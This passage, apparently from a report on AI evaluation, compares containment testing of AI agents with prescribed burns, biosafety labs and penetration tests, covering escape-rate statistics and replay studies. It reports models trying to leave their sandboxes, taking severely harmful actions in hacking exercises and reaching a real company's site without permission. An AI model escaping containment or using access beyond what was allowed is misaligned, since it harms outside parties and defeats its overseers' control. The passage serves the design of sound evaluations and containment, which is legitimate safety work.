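Suppose evaluators run *n* tests without an escape. If the tests are independent and the true escape rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit on the escape rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent. That value is close to 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces the rule to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

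Showing that the escape rate is below 1 per cent takes 299 tests without an escape, and showing that it is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000. If there is one escape, the second figure rises to about 4,700. The British institute's evaluation had 122 runs, so even with no escapes it could not have ruled out a rate as high as 2.4 per cent. Fire agencies have far more evidence. GAO's count of escapes puts the Forest Service's rate between about one in 1,600 and one in 860, if the burns are treated as independent.

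The number of tests can be misleading. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robot testing, warns that trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator. Suppose 3,000 clean runs cover 30 tasks, with 100 runs each, and an escape depends almost entirely on the task. The evaluators then have about 30 independent results, and up to 9.5 per cent of similar tasks could still lead to an escape. Four of Anthropic's six July cases came from repeated runs of one task. When agents can communicate, the whole batch may count as only one independent test.

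Published results often make such counting difficult. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines developers' zero or near-zero results. OpenAI's came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Some claims of 0 per cent did not include the number of trials.

Changing models cause a deeper problem. The 3/*n* rule assumes that every test has the same chance of an escape, including the next one. Anthropic's simulations after its incidents suggest how badly this can fail:

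| Claude model | Took a severely harmful action in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its sandbox during other coding work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

These rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models still differ greatly, with no simple trend. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the coding tasks but took a severely harmful action in a third of the hacking runs, so a good result on one kind of task doesn't guarantee a good result on another.

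Suppose a laboratory has 2,900 clean tests of older models and 100 of a new one. Pooling them gives an upper limit of 0.1 per cent, while the 100 tests of the new model alone give about 3 per cent. The older tests help only if the laboratory has good reason to think the new model behaves like the old ones, and a laboratory that replaces its models every few months may never reach 3,000 comparable tests.

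Even two versions of one model can differ. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with some exercises meant to teach it to respect limits, and another without them. The version without them did slightly worse on Anthropic's alignment tests, but the gap was within the variation between past training runs. Employees found that version more usable, so Anthropic chose it. Anthropic now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and that it probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

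Forests change too, as the drought at Las Dispensas showed. But pine needles at a given dampness burn much as they did ten years ago, so old fire records stay more useful than old records of AI tests.

Evaluators can learn more from each test by making it harder to pass. Kaur's illustrative testing method succeeds 90 per cent of the time if a system is unsafe and 10 per cent of the time if it is safe. A single failed attempt is then nine times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. With a set of fixed prompts, evaluators would need about 4,400 clean results to get equally strong evidence that the rate of harm is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. This supports Anthropic's advice to have a model try to escape its sandbox before the real test. A failed attempt is good evidence of safety only if the same method usually finds a flaw when there is one, which evaluators can check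 by planting flaws.

### Advantages that fire crews lack

Evaluators can run a test offline, whereas a burn has to take place outdoors. Simulation is improving, which weakens the usual objection that offline tests are less realistic. Williams and colleagues had one model imitate the software tools that another was using. A third model, asked to pick out the real session, chose the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. But the imitation relied on copies of the original code and records of earlier sessions. Evaluators have no such records for a hacking test in which the agent may explore anything on the internet.

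Operators can stop an agent in seconds, but only once someone has noticed a problem and found every copy of the agent. Stopping it doesn't remove anything it has left on other people's systems.

The most valuable advantage may be that reviewers can repeat an incident under the same conditions. No one can do that with the Unit 10 burn, but Anthropic replayed its incidents from the moment before each model took a harmful step. Mythos 5 held back in about 23 per cent of the replays of its run, and Opus 4.7 in about 17 per cent of its replays. The original outcomes were therefore likely but not certain, which reviewers could not have learned from a single transcript.

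Replays also let researchers change one detail at a time. Opus 4.7 went on to interact with the real company's site in about 69 per cent of unmodified replays. Adding a record that the company had existed for years made almost no difference. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23 per cent, and a message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. An agent, unlike a fire, can be told to stay within a boundary, but instructions are only a partial safeguard, since Mythos 5 kept going in its own replays until the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous.

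In a replay, researchers can restore the model and its sandbox, but not the websites and people the model interacted with outside it. They also need access to the model, and OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that even its own researchers couldn't query the model behind most of the July attack.

Finally, evaluators can postpone a test by a month and it will work just as well, whereas a burn crew that misses a few good days may lose the season. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026 and found problems in more than 10 per cent of them. Waiting is still risky if staff use the model before its capabilities have been measured, and a planned release date can pressure evaluators to go ahead, just as a short season can pressure a burn boss.

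### Biology laboratories and penetration tests

Two other fields deal with hazards that seem more like an AI agent. High-containment biology laboratories handle dangerous pathogens in sealed rooms, kept at lower air pressure so that any leak flows inwards. Penetration testers are security specialists whom an organisation hires to break into its systems.

A biology laboratory is a better model for the sandbox than a burn is. Laboratory staff assume that an escaped pathogen will spread, so they rely on enclosure rather than recapture. American biosafety guidance calls for testing the containment before work starts, every year, and after any significant modification. Evaluators could count a new model, tool or network setting as a significant modification and retest the whole sandbox. The comparison is limited because an agent, unlike a virus, can study its enclosure and often needs software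 from outside it to do its work.

Penetration testing is a closer match than fire for an agent's behaviour, since a skilled tester also looks for gaps and combines small weaknesses. Before a test starts, the client and the tester agree on written rules of engagement, which list the systems the tester may attack, the permitted methods and hours, and whom to call if something goes wrong. In Anthropic's four incidents, none of the prompts listed which systems were in scope, an omission that Anthropic's new rules correct.

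Evaluators could also give the agent a way to ask the person on duty about any system not on the list, and treat a lack of reply as a refusal. The prompt would have to tell the agent to ask, because Opus 4.7 questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5 per cent of replays.

Penetration testing is a closer analogy for a hacking test than prescribed burning is, but it would make a poor containment plan by itself. Clients trust human testers to follow the rules partly because breaking them could end a tester's career or lead to prosecution. An agent faces neither penalty, so evaluators should still give it rules but build a sandbox that will contain it even if it breaks them.
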